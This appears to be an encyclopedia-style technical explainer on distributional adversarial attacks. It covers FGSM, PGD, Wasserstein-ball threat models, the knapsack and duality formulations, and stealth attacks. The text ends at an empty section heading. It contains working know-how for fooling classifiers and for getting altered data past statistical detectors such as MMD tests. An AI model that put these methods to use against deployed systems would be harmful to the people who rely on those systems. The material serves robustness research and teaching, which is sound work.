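# Distributional adversarial attacks: perturbing a whole data distribution to test a model's robustness

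## What is a distributional adversarial attack?

A distributional adversarial attack tests a machine-learning model by altering a whole set of data, where the attacker's limit or goal is a distance between the clean set and the altered one. It extends research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong while their true label stays the same. Most attacks of that kind apply the same limit to each input separately, regardless of how much the others change. A distributional attack applies the limit, or the goal, to the dataset as a whole.

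Security is one reason to study such attacks, and doubt about the data is another. A test set is one sample from the world, and a slightly different sample might have produced a much worse score. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, connect the attacks with Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for doubt about whether one's description of the world is adequate at all, as opposed to chance with known odds. The same concern arises outside image recognition. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, attack neural networks that hedge financial options, because a network trained on simulated price paths will trade in a market that does not follow the simulator.

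Researchers have used the term "distributional adversarial attack" both for methods that keep the altered data statistically close to the clean data and for methods that push the two apart.

### Attacks on one input at a time

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. The weights $\theta$ are set by training. For a picture, $x$ is a list of colour values, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

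The natural measure of failure is a count, with 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. An attacker who wants to know which way to push the pixels gets little help from that count, since a tiny change to a picture nearly always leaves it where it was. Attackers therefore work with a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

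$$L(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_\theta(x)_y}}{\sum_k e^{f_\theta(x)_k}},$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label $y$. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without bound as that probability falls.

A per-sample attack (called "pointwise" in many papers) searches the inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ for an $x'$ with a high loss. The attacker's budget is $\varepsilon$. The distance is often the largest change to any colour value, written $\|x'-x\|_\infty$. A budget of 8/255 then lets each colour value shift by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which people rarely notice.

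*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends this budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per colour value, which gives how fast the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM uses only the signs of these entries and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no permitted change could raise it more. The increase would be $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Even a 32 by 32 pixel photograph in three colours has 3,072 entries, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large increase in the loss. Real networks are not linear, but FGSM works on them well enough that its inventors took its success as evidence of near-linear behaviour.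 In one of their experiments, a maxout network, a design of the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\beta$ and corrects course after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x^{(k)} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

$\mathrm{Proj}$ returns the nearest permitted point. Under the limit just described, it clips any colour value that differs from its original by more than $\varepsilon$ to the nearest edge of its range. The search starts at $x$ or at a random point nearby. Unlike FGSM, PGD can follow a curved loss because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

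PGD became the standard test of robustness through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which used it for adversarial training. This method finds the attacked version of each training input, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) explain PGD's reputation in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points ended at different altered images with similar loss values, which suggested that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. This is an empirical finding, and even a strong attack gives only an upper estimate of a model's adversarial accuracy, which is its accuracy under the worst change within the budget. The estimate may be too high because PGD can miss a nearby image that the model misclassifies.

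FGSM and PGD both need the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks. They also attack each picture in a dataset separately. How much the attacker changed one picture, and whether the change worked, doesn't affect how the attacker may change another.

### Measuring the distance between datasets

To state a limit for a whole dataset one first has to turn the dataset into a distribution. The empirical distribution of $N$ labelled inputs puts weight $1/N$ on each:

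$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_{(x_i,\,y_i)},$$

where $\delta$ marks a unit of weight sitting at a single point. An attacker who alters the inputs moves those points and so produces another distribution, $Q$. The literature on distributional attacks relies mainly on three ways of comparing $P$ and $Q$, and they can disagree badly about the same alteration.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares densities:

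$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is the average, over data drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. It works poorly on raw datasets. If one photograph is shifted by a millionth, to a point where the clean set has no photograph, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence becomes infinite. Anyone who applies KL divergence to altered images must first replace the isolated points with a smooth density.

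Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works directly on two samples. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that returns a high number for two similar items and a low one for dissimilar items. With clean items $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and altered items $x'_1,\dots,x'_N$, a simple estimate is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x'_j).$$

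This is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. If both samples come from the same source, the terms nearly cancel. MMD is often used as the statistic in a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The test pools the items, shuffles them into two random groups many times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, note that such a test could in principle detect any discrepancy between two datasets, although earlier researchers had found that it missed adversarial attacks. How well the test works depends heavily on the kernel. According to Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, it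 does poorly on raw inputs when the data have complex structure, and recent detectors apply it to a neural network's internal representations instead.

The Wasserstein distance is a transport cost. Picture the weight of $P$ as heaps of earth that someone must rearrange into $Q$. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much weight goes from each old position $z$ to each new position $z'$, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

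$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\ d(z,z')^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ determines how heavily long moves count. Suppose an attacker moves one photograph in a hundred by a distance of 1 and leaves the others unchanged, and that no other rearrangement producing the same distribution gives a smaller distance. Then $W_1$ is 0.01 and $W_2$ is 0.1. At $p=\infty$, the distance is the largest single move, which is 1. All distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one form a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

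The formula leaves open what it costs to move from one labelled input to another. Bai and colleagues set

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y',\end{cases}$$

so that inputs may move for a price while labels may not change at all. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, use the same rule. Without it, a very cheap way to make a classifier look bad would be to relabel the data.

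Bai and colleagues stress that Wasserstein distance has a practical advantage here, because it can be small even when two distributions share no points. Moving the photograph by a millionth made KL divergence infinite, but it adds almost nothing to the Wasserstein distance.

### Three aims under one name

One family of methods looks for the most damaging distribution inside a Wasserstein ball. It is convenient to call these worst-case attacks:

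$$\max_{Q\,:\,W_p(P,Q)\,\le\,\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\ L(x,y).$$

The distance acts purely as a fence. The attacker earns nothing by staying well inside it. At $p=\infty$ the fence restricts the largest single move, every input gets the same allowance, and the problem reduces to the ordinary per-sample one that PGD tries to solve. At a finite $p$ the constraint applies to an average. If each input $x_i$ moves to its own altered version $x'_i$, the attack is permissible as long as

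$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|x_i-x'_i\|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon.$$

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) accordingly treats $p=\infty$ as the per-sample case and $p=2$ as the distributional one.

Versions of the attack differ in the data, the quantity being maximised and the changes the attacker can make. In work by He and colleagues, the data are price paths and the loss measures the hedger's financial risk. Le and colleagues maximise the share of errors directly, though the surrogate can be used instead. They also let the attacker split an item, so that part of a photograph's weight moves to an altered copy while the rest stays on the original. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) gives the attacker two budgets, one for changing how much weight each data point carries and one for moving the points.

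A stealth attack has a different purpose: cause errors while making the altered set hard to tell from a clean one. In general form the attacker minimises

$$\text{(loss of failing to mislead the model)} + \gamma \cdot D(\text{altered set},\ \text{clean set}),$$

with a separate limit on the change to each input still in force. $D$ is some measure of statistical difference; Kaya and colleagues, in what they name the statistical indistinguishability attack, use MMD on the network's representations. The weight $\gamma$ sets the exchange rate between the two goals, since an attacker who insists on perfect camouflage will mislead the model less often.

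Displacement attacks put the divergence into the objective with the opposite sign. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, maximise the loss plus a constant times the KL divergence from the original distribution. Another version pulls the altered images towards the distribution of another class, so that an altered cat picture moves away from cats and towards dogs.

So a stealth attack minimises a divergence, a worst-case attack only limits one, and a displacement attack may increase one.

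Stealth and displacement attacks take opposite approaches, but both start from much the same observation. Zheng and colleagues cite studies in which adversarial images lie mostly in regions where natural data are improbable, and they infer that pushing images into those regions should make an attack stronger. Kaya and colleagues point out that many detectors assume a statistical difference between adversarial and natural inputs, and they design an attack to remove it. These approaches don't contradict each other, because the first aims to increase the model's errors and the second to avoid detection. Readers therefore can't tell from "distributional attack" in a title whether the altered data look more or less natural than PGD's output.

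A statistical test can detect a worst-case attack even when the Wasserstein distance between the clean and perturbed data is small. If an attacker shifts every image by one hundredth of a standard deviation along a single feature, the distance is tiny and nobody could see the shift in one image. But the average of 100,000 shifted images would be about three standard errors from the known clean average, and a simple test would probably flag it. A Wasserstein limit restricts how far the data move, while detection depends on how many images the detector can pool and which features it compares.

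Bai and colleagues trace the idea of limiting an attacker by a Wasserstein ball to Staib and Jegelka in 2017 and Sinha and colleagues in 2018. They observe that papers which used the idea to motivate a training method then tested the trained networks with per-sample attacks. They believe their own 2023 attack was the first carried out under the distributional limit. Zheng and colleagues had published a "distributionally adversarial attack" five years earlier, but that doesn't contradict this claim, because they used the word in a different sense and their experiments capped the change to each image separately, as PGD does.

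### A swap that changes no input

Suppose a dataset has two items, input 0 with label A and input 1 with label B. A classifier that answers A for anything below 0.5 and B for anything above gets both right. Swapping the inputs but not the labels gives input 1 the label A and input 0 the label B, so the classifier gets both wrong.

The attack cuts accuracy from 100% to 0% without changing the distribution of the inputs. The input set is {0, 1} both before and after, so the KL divergence, the MMD under any kernel, and the Wasserstein distance are all zero when computed on the inputs alone.

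The result is different when the comparison includes labels and no label may change. The weight on (0, A) can then move only to (1, A), and the weight on (1, B) only to (0, B). Both moves have length 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 for every $p$. KL divergence on the labelled pairs is infinite because the old and new pairs have nothing in common. If relabelling were allowed and counted as a distance of 0.1, the optimal plan would leave the inputs in place and relabel both items, giving a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The same change to the data therefore has a size of 0, 0.1, 1 or infinity, depending on whether the comparison includes labels and how it measures change.

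In this example, the two attackers would choose different perturbations. A worst-case attacker only needs to push each input just over the threshold, from 0 to 0.51 and from 1 to 0.49. This does the same damage as the full swap but moves the distribution only 0.51 under the label-preserving distance, about half as far. A stealth attacker would do better with the swap, which leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The smaller push leaves the inputs at {0.49, 0.51}, where there were none before, so a detector that compares inputs would easily catch it. The swap would also get past a detector that sorts inputs by the model's predictions, since the model predicts one A and one B before and after.

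A detector on a live system has no access to true labels, since the classifier would be unnecessary if they were available. Comparing inputs alone is therefore the natural choice for studying detection, while researchers measuring accuracy would naturally use a label-preserving distance. These two comparisons give different results on the same data, so saying that an attack stays "close" to the clean data means little without specifying whether the comparison covers inputs with or without labels, pixels or internal representations, and single items or whole sets.

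If we apply the toy example to real pictures, budgets have to be small enough for the original label to remain true. Turning a photograph of a cat all the way into a photograph of a dog would change the true label, so the result would no longer be an adversarial example.

### Attacks with similar names

Some attacks use a Wasserstein distance within a single picture. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat an image as brightness spread over its pixels and measure a change by how much brightness moves and how far. Shifting a whole picture one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure, though it may alter many colour values drastically. Making every pixel a little greyer can be a large change, because brightness has to move across the image. With a limit equivalent to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel,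 their attack cut the accuracy of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, from 94.7% to 3%. This is a per-sample attack because every picture has its own limit, and Wong and colleagues contrast it with the work of Sinha and colleagues, who perturb the data distribution.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, found that the earlier attack used much less perturbation than it was allowed, because it only approximated the projection that returns the image to the permitted range after each step. In a test on random vectors, the correct projection was 0.5 from the starting point, but the approximation returned points between 0.267 and 0.437 away, depending on its settings. With exact projection and a radius of only 0.005, their attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% under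 the earlier attack.

*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses "distributional" to mean a learned distribution of perturbations around each input, rather than a single perturbation. It sets no shared limit on the perturbations across the dataset.

Image generators give the word yet another meaning. A text-to-image model returns a different picture each time it runs, so one prompt corresponds to a whole distribution of pictures. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, look for a slightly altered prompt $c'$ that shifts this distribution as far as possible from the one that the original prompt $c$ produces:

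$$\max_{c'}\ D\big(p_\theta(x\,|\,c')\,\|\,p_\theta(x\,|\,c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(c,c')\le\varepsilon.$$

Neither distribution can be written down explicitly, so the attack estimates the divergence between them from a handful of generated images, using MMD, approximations to KL divergence or a t-test. The permitted changes are typing errors, lookalike characters and soundalike spellings, which imitate human mistakes. The search needs no access to the model's weights. It removes each word from the prompt in turn to find which ones affect the images most. It then tries five random misspellings of the most influential word and keeps the one that shifts the output furthest, moving on to the next word if necessary. The attacker changes only a single prompt, and both of the distributions being compared are distributions of the model's output.

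## Why is an attacker with a shared budget stronger than one limited on every input?

An attacker with a shared budget can carry out any attack that a per-input limit allows. It can also use less of the budget on inputs where perturbation wouldn't cause an error, and more on inputs where a larger perturbation would.

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows and may do. In the Wasserstein threat model, the attacker knows the classifier and the clean distribution $P$, and may replace $P$ with any distribution $Q$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The labels stay fixed. The attacker wants the classifier to be wrong as often as possible, so the worst-case error is

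$$R_p(\varepsilon) = \max_{Q\,:\,W_p(P,Q)\,\le\,\varepsilon}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big(f_\theta \text{ misclassifies } x\big),$$

and the adversarial accuracy is $1-R_p(\varepsilon)$. This is the worst-case attack of the previous section, with a count of errors in place of the surrogate loss.

### From a limit on each input to a limit on the average

Staib and Jegelka proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017) that, for every $p$, the shared-budget attacker does at least as much damage as the per-sample attacker with the same $\varepsilon$. The best per-sample attack can be read as a transport plan that moves no input farther than $\varepsilon$. The average of the distances moved, each raised to the power $p$, is therefore at most $\varepsilon^p$, so the altered distribution lies inside the Wasserstein ball. The shared-budget attacker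 can choose that same distribution or a more damaging one.

At $p=\infty$, the two threat models coincide. An attacker with a shared budget can do no more damage than one limited on every input, because it can't transfer unused allowance from one input to another.

Lowering $p$ enlarges the ball. For any list of moves, $(\text{average of } \text{move}^p)^{1/p}$ grows or stays the same as $p$ rises, so any distribution within the $W_2$ budget is also within the $W_1$ budget. At a given $\varepsilon$, the $W_1$ attacker is therefore the strongest. Raising $p$ brings the shared budget closer to a limit on each input. Staib and Jegelka observed this in an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks against a shared-budget attacker with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and recorded how much of the budget each image received. As they raised $p$ from 2 to 7, the amounts clustered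 more and more tightly around 0.1, which is what a per-sample attack would give every image.

The proof allows for a tie, although Bai and colleagues call the distributional threat "strictly stronger" at finite $p$. Whether the attacker gains from a shared budget depends on where the inputs lie. A per-sample attacker can move each image by at most $\varepsilon$. That allowance is useless for an image that needs a move of $3\varepsilon$, and most of it is left over for an image that needs only $0.2\,\varepsilon$. A shared budget lets the attacker pool these unused allowances. If the attacker's objective is the number of errors, the gain is strict whenever some correctly classified inputs lie farther than $\varepsilon$ from an error but not infinitely far. There is no gain if every input is already within $\varepsilon$ of an error, or if the classifier gives the same answer to everything, since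 no movement changes its output.

### Filling a knapsack

The attacker's problem becomes simple once one number is known for each input. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, define an input's distance to misclassification as the length of the shortest move that makes the classifier get it wrong:

$$d_i = \min\big\{\|x'-x_i\| \,:\, f_\theta \text{ misclassifies } x' \text{ given the label } y_i\big\}.$$

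For an input that the classifier already gets wrong, $d_i$ is zero. An attacker who is counting errors has no reason to send an input anywhere except to its nearest error, and no reason to move it at all if it won't get that far. All that remains is to decide how much of each input's weight to move. Writing $v_i$ for that amount, the attacker solves

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^N v_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^N d_i^{\,p}\,v_i \le \varepsilon^p,\qquad 0\le v_i\le \tfrac{1}{N}.$$

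Ho-Nguyen and Wright recognise this as a fractional knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable load that fits in a bag of limited capacity when items can be cut to fit. They write it for a general transport cost, which for $W_p$ is the distance raised to the power $p$. A unit of weight is worth the same whichever input it comes from, so the attacker should start with the inputs closest to an error. The attacker sorts the inputs by this distance, moves each in turn to its nearest error, and stops when the budget runs out.

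Suppose four inputs, each with weight 1/4, lie at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from misclassification, and $\varepsilon=1$. The classifier gets all four right on clean data. Moving an input's full weight the distance $d$ needed to misclassify it uses $d^p/4$ of the shared budget.

| | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the input at distance 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | within reach |
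| Cost of the input at distance 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | within reach |
| Cost of the input at distance 2 | 0.5 | 1 | out of reach |
| Cost of the input at distance 4 | 1 | 4 | out of reach |
| Budget | 1 in total | 1 in total | 1 for each move |
| Adversarial accuracy | 21.9% | 32.8% | 50% |
| The same, if each input must move whole or not at all | 25% | 50% | 50% |

At $p=\infty$ the attacker can flip only the two inputs within distance 1. At $p=2$ flipping those two uses 0.3125 of the budget, which leaves 0.6875. Moving all of the input at distance 2 would take 1, so the attacker moves 68.75% of it. The total weight moved into error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.172, and accuracy falls to 32.8%. At $p=1$ long moves use relatively less of the budget. Moving the three nearest inputs takes 0.875, and the remaining 0.125 is enough to move an eighth of the input at distance 4, so accuracy falls to 21.9%.

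A shared budget can also distinguish between classifiers that have the same per-sample accuracy. Suppose a second classifier has its four inputs at distances 1, 1, 1.01 and 1.01. At $p=\infty$ and $\varepsilon=1$, its accuracy is 50%, the same as the first one's. At $p=2$, its accuracy is about 1%, because the two inputs that the per-sample attacker couldn't reach are only just out of range. Per-sample accuracy depends only on how many inputs lie beyond $\varepsilon$, while accuracy at a finite $p$ also depends on how far beyond it they lie.

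Ho-Nguyen and Wright express the same thing with conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages over the worst fraction of outcomes. The attacker needs the least budget to make a fraction $\rho$ of the data wrong by moving the inputs nearest to an error. The amount needed is $\rho$ times the average for those inputs, and the worst-case error stays at or below $\rho$ exactly when this amount is at least as large as the budget. In the example with $p=1$, moving the nearest 78.1% of the weight uses exactly 1 unit of budget, and the worst-case error is 78.1%. A model's robustness to this attacker therefore depends on how far its most vulnerable inputs are from an error on average. Large margins on the safest inputs don't help until the attacker has moved all the others.

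Le and colleagues point out that sharing out the budget is easy once the distances are known, but computing them exactly for a neural network can be difficult. An attack usually finds a misclassified image near the original, but not necessarily the nearest one. If the distances are too long, the knapsack calculation gives an accuracy that is too high, so the result is an upper estimate, as it is with PGD.

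### What it means to split an input

The difference between 32.8% and 50% in the table comes entirely from moving 68.75% of one input's weight. The weight stands for how often the input turns up, so an attacker can alter some of its appearances and leave the rest alone. If the same photograph reaches the classifier a thousand times, the attacker alters 687 or 688 of the copies. If it arrives only once, the attacker can alter it at random with a probability of 68.75%. The accuracy of 32.8% is then an average over many such draws, while any single draw gives either 50% or 25%. A random attack also keeps to the budget only on average. When the draw moves the input at distance 2, the attack uses 1.3125, which is over the limit.

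On a fixed test set where each file appears once, an attacker can't split an input by moving only part of its probability. This hardly matters if the set is large. The greedy rule moves the inputs one by one and can leave only the last one partly moved, so on a set of $N$ inputs, giving up that fraction changes the accuracy by less than $1/N$, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 images. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows more generally, for other losses too, that some worst-case distribution moves $N-1$ of the $N$ points whole and splits at most one between two destinations. For a loss whose slope never exceeds $L$, Staib and Jegelka show that ignoring this split has an effect of at most $LD/N$, where $D$ is the longest distance that any point moves.

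Splitting makes the most difference when the budget is tiny compared with the weight of one input. With the same four inputs, $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, moving the whole of the nearest input would take a budget of 0.125, so an attacker who can't split can't lower accuracy at all. An attacker who can split moves four fifths of that input and lowers accuracy to 80%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright give a general formula for $W_1$ budgets this small, in which the worst-case error is the clean error plus $\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the distance to misclassification of the nearest correctly classified input. On a real test set, the formula stops applying once the budget is large enough to move one whole image.

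### One price for all inputs

A shared budget seems to tie all the inputs together, since whatever the attacker spends on one is no longer there for the others. A duality theorem removes nearly all of this dependence. Let $\ell$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, which may be the count of errors or a surrogate. Then

$$\max_{Q\,:\,W_p(P,Q)\,\le\,\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell(x,y)\;=\;\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\,\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\ \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

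The right-hand side has no limit on movement. Instead, the attacker perturbs each input separately to maximise the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost. The inputs affect one another only through $\gamma$, which is the same for all of them.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Any attack within the budget has an average cost of at most $\varepsilon^p$, so for any $\gamma \ge 0$, its loss is at most its loss minus $\gamma$ times its cost, plus $\gamma\varepsilon^p$. Maximizing this sum without the budget limit can only raise it, and gives the expression in curly brackets. Every $\gamma$ therefore gives an upper bound on the damage. The harder half is to show that the bound from the best $\gamma$ equals the maximum damage. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved this under very weak conditions, which allow discontinuous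 losses such as an error count. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state it for continuous losses and base a training method on it.

For an error count, an input at distance $d_i$ is worth attacking only if the penalty $\gamma d_i^{\,p}$ is below 1, the gain from one error. For the four inputs with $p=2$, the best $\gamma$ is 1/4. Flipping the inputs at distances 0.5 and 1 incurs penalties of 0.0625 and 0.25, for net gains of 0.9375 and 0.75. The penalty at distance 2 is exactly 1, which leaves no net gain, and the input at distance 4 isn't worth attacking because its penalty would be 4. The average net gain over the four inputs is 0.422, and adding $\gamma\varepsilon^2=0.25$ gives a worst-case error of 67.2%, the same as the knapsack gave. Setting $\gamma$ to 1/16 gives a correct but loose bound of 73.0%,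 while setting it to 1 gives a useless bound of 118.75%, since an error rate can't exceed 100%.

The Lagrange multiplier on the budget, here $1/4$, is also the rate at which the worst-case error grows with $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon^2$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the worst-case error rises by $0.1/4 = 0.025$, or 2.5 percentage points.

The penalty doesn't fully determine the attack. At a penalty of 1/4, the attacker does equally well moving all, none or any part of the input at distance 2, and only the budget fixes the share at 68.75%. Staib and Jegelka note that no formula gives the penalty that corresponds to a chosen $\varepsilon$. One can search for it, or fix the penalty and accept whatever budget results, as Sinha and colleagues do.

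A smooth loss changes how the attacker divides the budget among images. Suppose that the loss rises at a constant rate of 1 per unit of distance for one image and 3 for another, and that $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$. For an image with slope $s$, the attacker chooses the distance $r$ that maximizes $s\,r-\gamma r^2$, where the penalty $\gamma$ is the same for both images. The best distance is $r=s/(2\gamma)$, which is proportional to the slope. Using the whole budget gives distances of about 0.45 and 1.34. The average loss rises by 2.24, compared with 2 for an attacker who must move each image by at most 1. An attacker who counts errors would leave some images untouched, but this one moves both and moves the more sensitive image three times as far.

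### Is an average limit realistic?

An attacker with a shared budget is stronger because it can move some inputs a long way, but doing so can make their labels wrong. Researchers chose small per-sample budgets so that people would not notice the change and the true label would remain correct. An average limit guarantees neither for a particular image. On a test set of 10,000 images, a $W_2$ attacker who uses the whole budget on one image can move it by $100\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, that is about three times the range from black to full brightness, so the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, or with anything else. The infinite transport cost of relabelling doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the label "cat" fixed. If the classifier then correctly predicts "dog", that counts as an error.

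The budget limits how often this can happen. At most $1/k^p$ of the weight can move by $k\varepsilon$ or more, because moving a larger share that far would exceed the budget on its own. At $p=2$, at most a quarter of the weight can move by $2\varepsilon$ or more, and at most 1% by $10\varepsilon$ or more. At $p=1$, those limits rise to a half and a tenth. The objection is therefore much more serious for $W_1$ than for $W_2$, and a large drop in accuracy under $W_1$ needs a check on how far the images moved.

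One remedy is to combine the two limits by assigning infinite cost to any move beyond some length. Sinha and colleagues similarly use infinite costs to confine an attack to a small region of an image. In the four-input example, a cap of 2 on each move would raise the $W_1$ accuracy from 21.9% to 25% and leave the $W_2$ accuracy unchanged. The duality still holds with such additions, and *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) states a version that allows several budgets at once and infinite costs.

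A cap solves the problem of visible changes but doesn't explain why an attacker would face an average limit at all. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security purposes must offer at least one sufficiently motivating example of them. This requirement applies to attack rules in general, and an average limit is hard to justify under it. An attacker who fears being noticed has to worry more about the most conspicuous image than about the average, and an attacker without that fear has no reason to keep the average low. Attackers do divide money and computing time among inputs, but neither has much to do with how far a pixel's value shifts.

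A per-sample limit doesn't describe real attackers well either, which partly answers the objection. The usual robustness test takes a random sample of clean images and looks for the worst change to each. Goodfellow (2019) argues in *A Research Agenda* that this isn't a true worst case, because the starting images are random. Some attackers can choose them. They can also send the same image repeatedly, which breaks the assumption that inputs are independent.

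In his simplest example, the attacker doesn't perturb anything. A classifier has an error rate of 2% on natural images, and the attacker may send it 10,000 images. The attacker sends ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, and then sends that image another 9,950 times. The total error rate is 99.51%. To keep it to 5%, the classifier would need a natural error rate of about one in 10,000. Adversarial training doesn't help, since it generally doesn't lower the error rate on natural images and often raises it.

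How realistic this is depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. In one of Goodfellow's examples, someone wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition system at a guarded entrance. They risk arrest each time they fail, so they can't experiment much unless they can buy a copy of the system and test it elsewhere. In another, someone who wants to get a faked image past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts and spread the one that passes. The detector's average performance hardly matters to this attacker. Goodfellow recommends models that keep changing after deployment, and illustrates the idea with a classifier that refuses to answer when it sees an input for a second time. An attacker with a copy of the model could defeat this classifier by collecting 10,000 different mistakes in advance.

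These attackers show that damage depends on how an attacker distributes effort across inputs, which a per-sample limit leaves out. But they don't justify the Wasserstein ball. Goodfellow's attacker turns the whole stream of data into copies of one image with one label, and its power comes from changing how often each input appears. A Wasserstein attacker that can't change labels has to keep every class exactly as common as before. Under that constraint, Goodfellow's distribution is infinitely far from a clean set with ten classes, so no finite budget would permit the attack.

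The other reply is to do without an attacker. Blanchet and Murthy wrote about insurance and finance, where an analyst picks a probability model that is simple enough to compute with, knowing that it is partly wrong. The ball contains the alternative models within a chosen tolerance. The worst case over the ball bounds the risk whichever of these models is true, so the bound is useful even if nobody carries out the worst case. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* describes the members of its ball as plausible models that "one is not willing to rule out".

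An average limit suits this purpose better than a limit on each input. If next year's photographs come from a slightly different camera, most will change a little and a few will change a lot, so it would be strange to assume that none will change by more than 8/255. Staib and Jegelka also hope that the ball around a sample will contain the distribution the sample came from, as it should once the sample is large enough.

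With a usual image budget such as 8/255, a ball around 10,000 test images is very unlikely to contain the distribution of all photographs, because a new photograph nearly always differs from every test image by far more than that in some colour value. Because the labels are fixed, the ball also excludes any change in how common each class is. If cats make up 10% of the test set and 10.1% of future data, the distance between the two distributions is infinite, however similar the pictures are.

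## How is the worst distribution found in practice?

The exact distance from an input to its nearest error is hard to compute for a neural network, so practical attacks either estimate it or do without it.

A linear classifier with two classes has no such difficulty. It computes a score $a\cdot x+b$ and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An input's distance to the nearest error is then

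$$d=\frac{|a\cdot x+b|}{\|a\|_*},$$

where the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ depends on how the attacker measures a change. For Euclidean distance it is the Euclidean length of $a$. For the largest change to any colour value it is the sum of the absolute weights. If the score is 2 and the absolute weights add up to 100, shifting every colour value by 0.02 brings the image to the boundary.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each region of inputs where the same units stay active, and the formula works there. But the nearest error may lie in a different region from the input, and a thousand units allow up to $2^{1000}$ combinations of active and inactive units. Exact solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of units.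 If a solver finds an error at distance 0.3, it must still rule out every closer error to prove that this one is the nearest.

### Following the gradient of the whole dataset

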